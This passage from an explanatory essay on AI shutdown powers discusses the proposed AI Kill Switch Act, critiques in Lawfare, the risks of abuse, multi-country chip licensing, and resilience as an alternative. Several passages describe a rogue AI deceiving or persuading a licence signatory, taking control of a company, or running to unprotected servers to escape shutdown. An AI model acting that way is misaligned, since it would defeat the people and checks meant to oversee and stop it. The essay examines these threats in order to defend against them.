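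The order worked because one company controlled access to both models. Its effect went much further than its wording, since American customers also lost access. In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government showed it has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal rules for when to use it. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the article.

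Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier make a related criticism of proposals for new powers in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), also published by Lawfare. They think lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

The AI Kill Switch Act addresses some of this. It names the official who decides, lists the possible actions and requires a report to Congress after every order. Its trigger is still very broad, because AI systems often pursue goals their developers didn't intend, usually harmless ones. The requirement for a proportionate response should prevent a shutdown over something trivial, but the same department judges what is proportionate.

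Correcting a mistaken order could also take time. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would then have up to five days to answer. The order would stay in force throughout, and if the department didn't answer, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. A false alarm could therefore leave hospitals or power companies that relied on the model without it for a week or more.

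An official could abuse a shutdown power by threatening to use it on a company that had criticised the government, or by sparing one that had supported it. Someone outside the government might also steal it. The 2024 licence proposal includes a warning that criminals could attack a switch built into chips. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the AI Kill Switch Act would cause a disaster. That is hard to believe, because the bill mostly requires companies to be able to turn off their own products. The worry would be more serious if one key could stop every AI chip in the world.

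Governments could divide the power to shut down AI chips among several people or countries. If the chips run on renewable licences and five countries must all sign each renewal, any one of them can stop the world's chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, all five must refuse before anything stops, and a rogue AI would need to persuade or deceive only one of them. If three of the five must sign, no country could stop the chips or keep them running on its own, but three governments would have to agree to refuse during an emergency.

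Central control can also concentrate AI. If only a few approved companies can train or run advanced models, they and their governments gain a great deal of influence over everyone else. An AI that took control of one of them would face fewer rivals able to resist it. Yet the same concentration makes the AI easier to find and shut down, so a policy that reduces one danger may increase the other.

### Preparing for the spread

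The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should spend less effort on preventing the spread of capable AI and more on living with it safely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that restrictions will become harder to enforce as models get cheaper to build, and that limiting AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning measures that make harm less likely and recovery easier whichever AI is involved, such as repairing software faster and strengthening protections against biological attacks.

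Resilience doesn't require knowing how many developers there are. Once a flaw is repaired, no AI can exploit it, whether it is one of Anthropic's models, K3 or a copy that nobody knows about. Helen Toner's adaptation buffer helps only if people use it for this kind of work. Resilience also doesn't give anyone a shutdown switch to abuse, and the repairs are useful even if no AI ever goes rogue.

The case is weaker for a superintelligence than for the models people have now. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, with people remaining in control, so there would be time to adapt. During "Black October", specialists already struggled to fix software flaws as fast as people found them. An AI much better at finding flaws could get further ahead of the specialists, and it might persuade or deceive people even if their computers were secure.

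Resilience and shutdown powers can support each other, though. A hospital that can work for a week without its AI model is less vulnerable to an attack, and the government can order a shutdown with less fear of harming patients. Companies that protect their servers from intruders also leave a rogue AI with fewer places to run. These measures don't need a treaty, and the organisations that benefit can start on them now.
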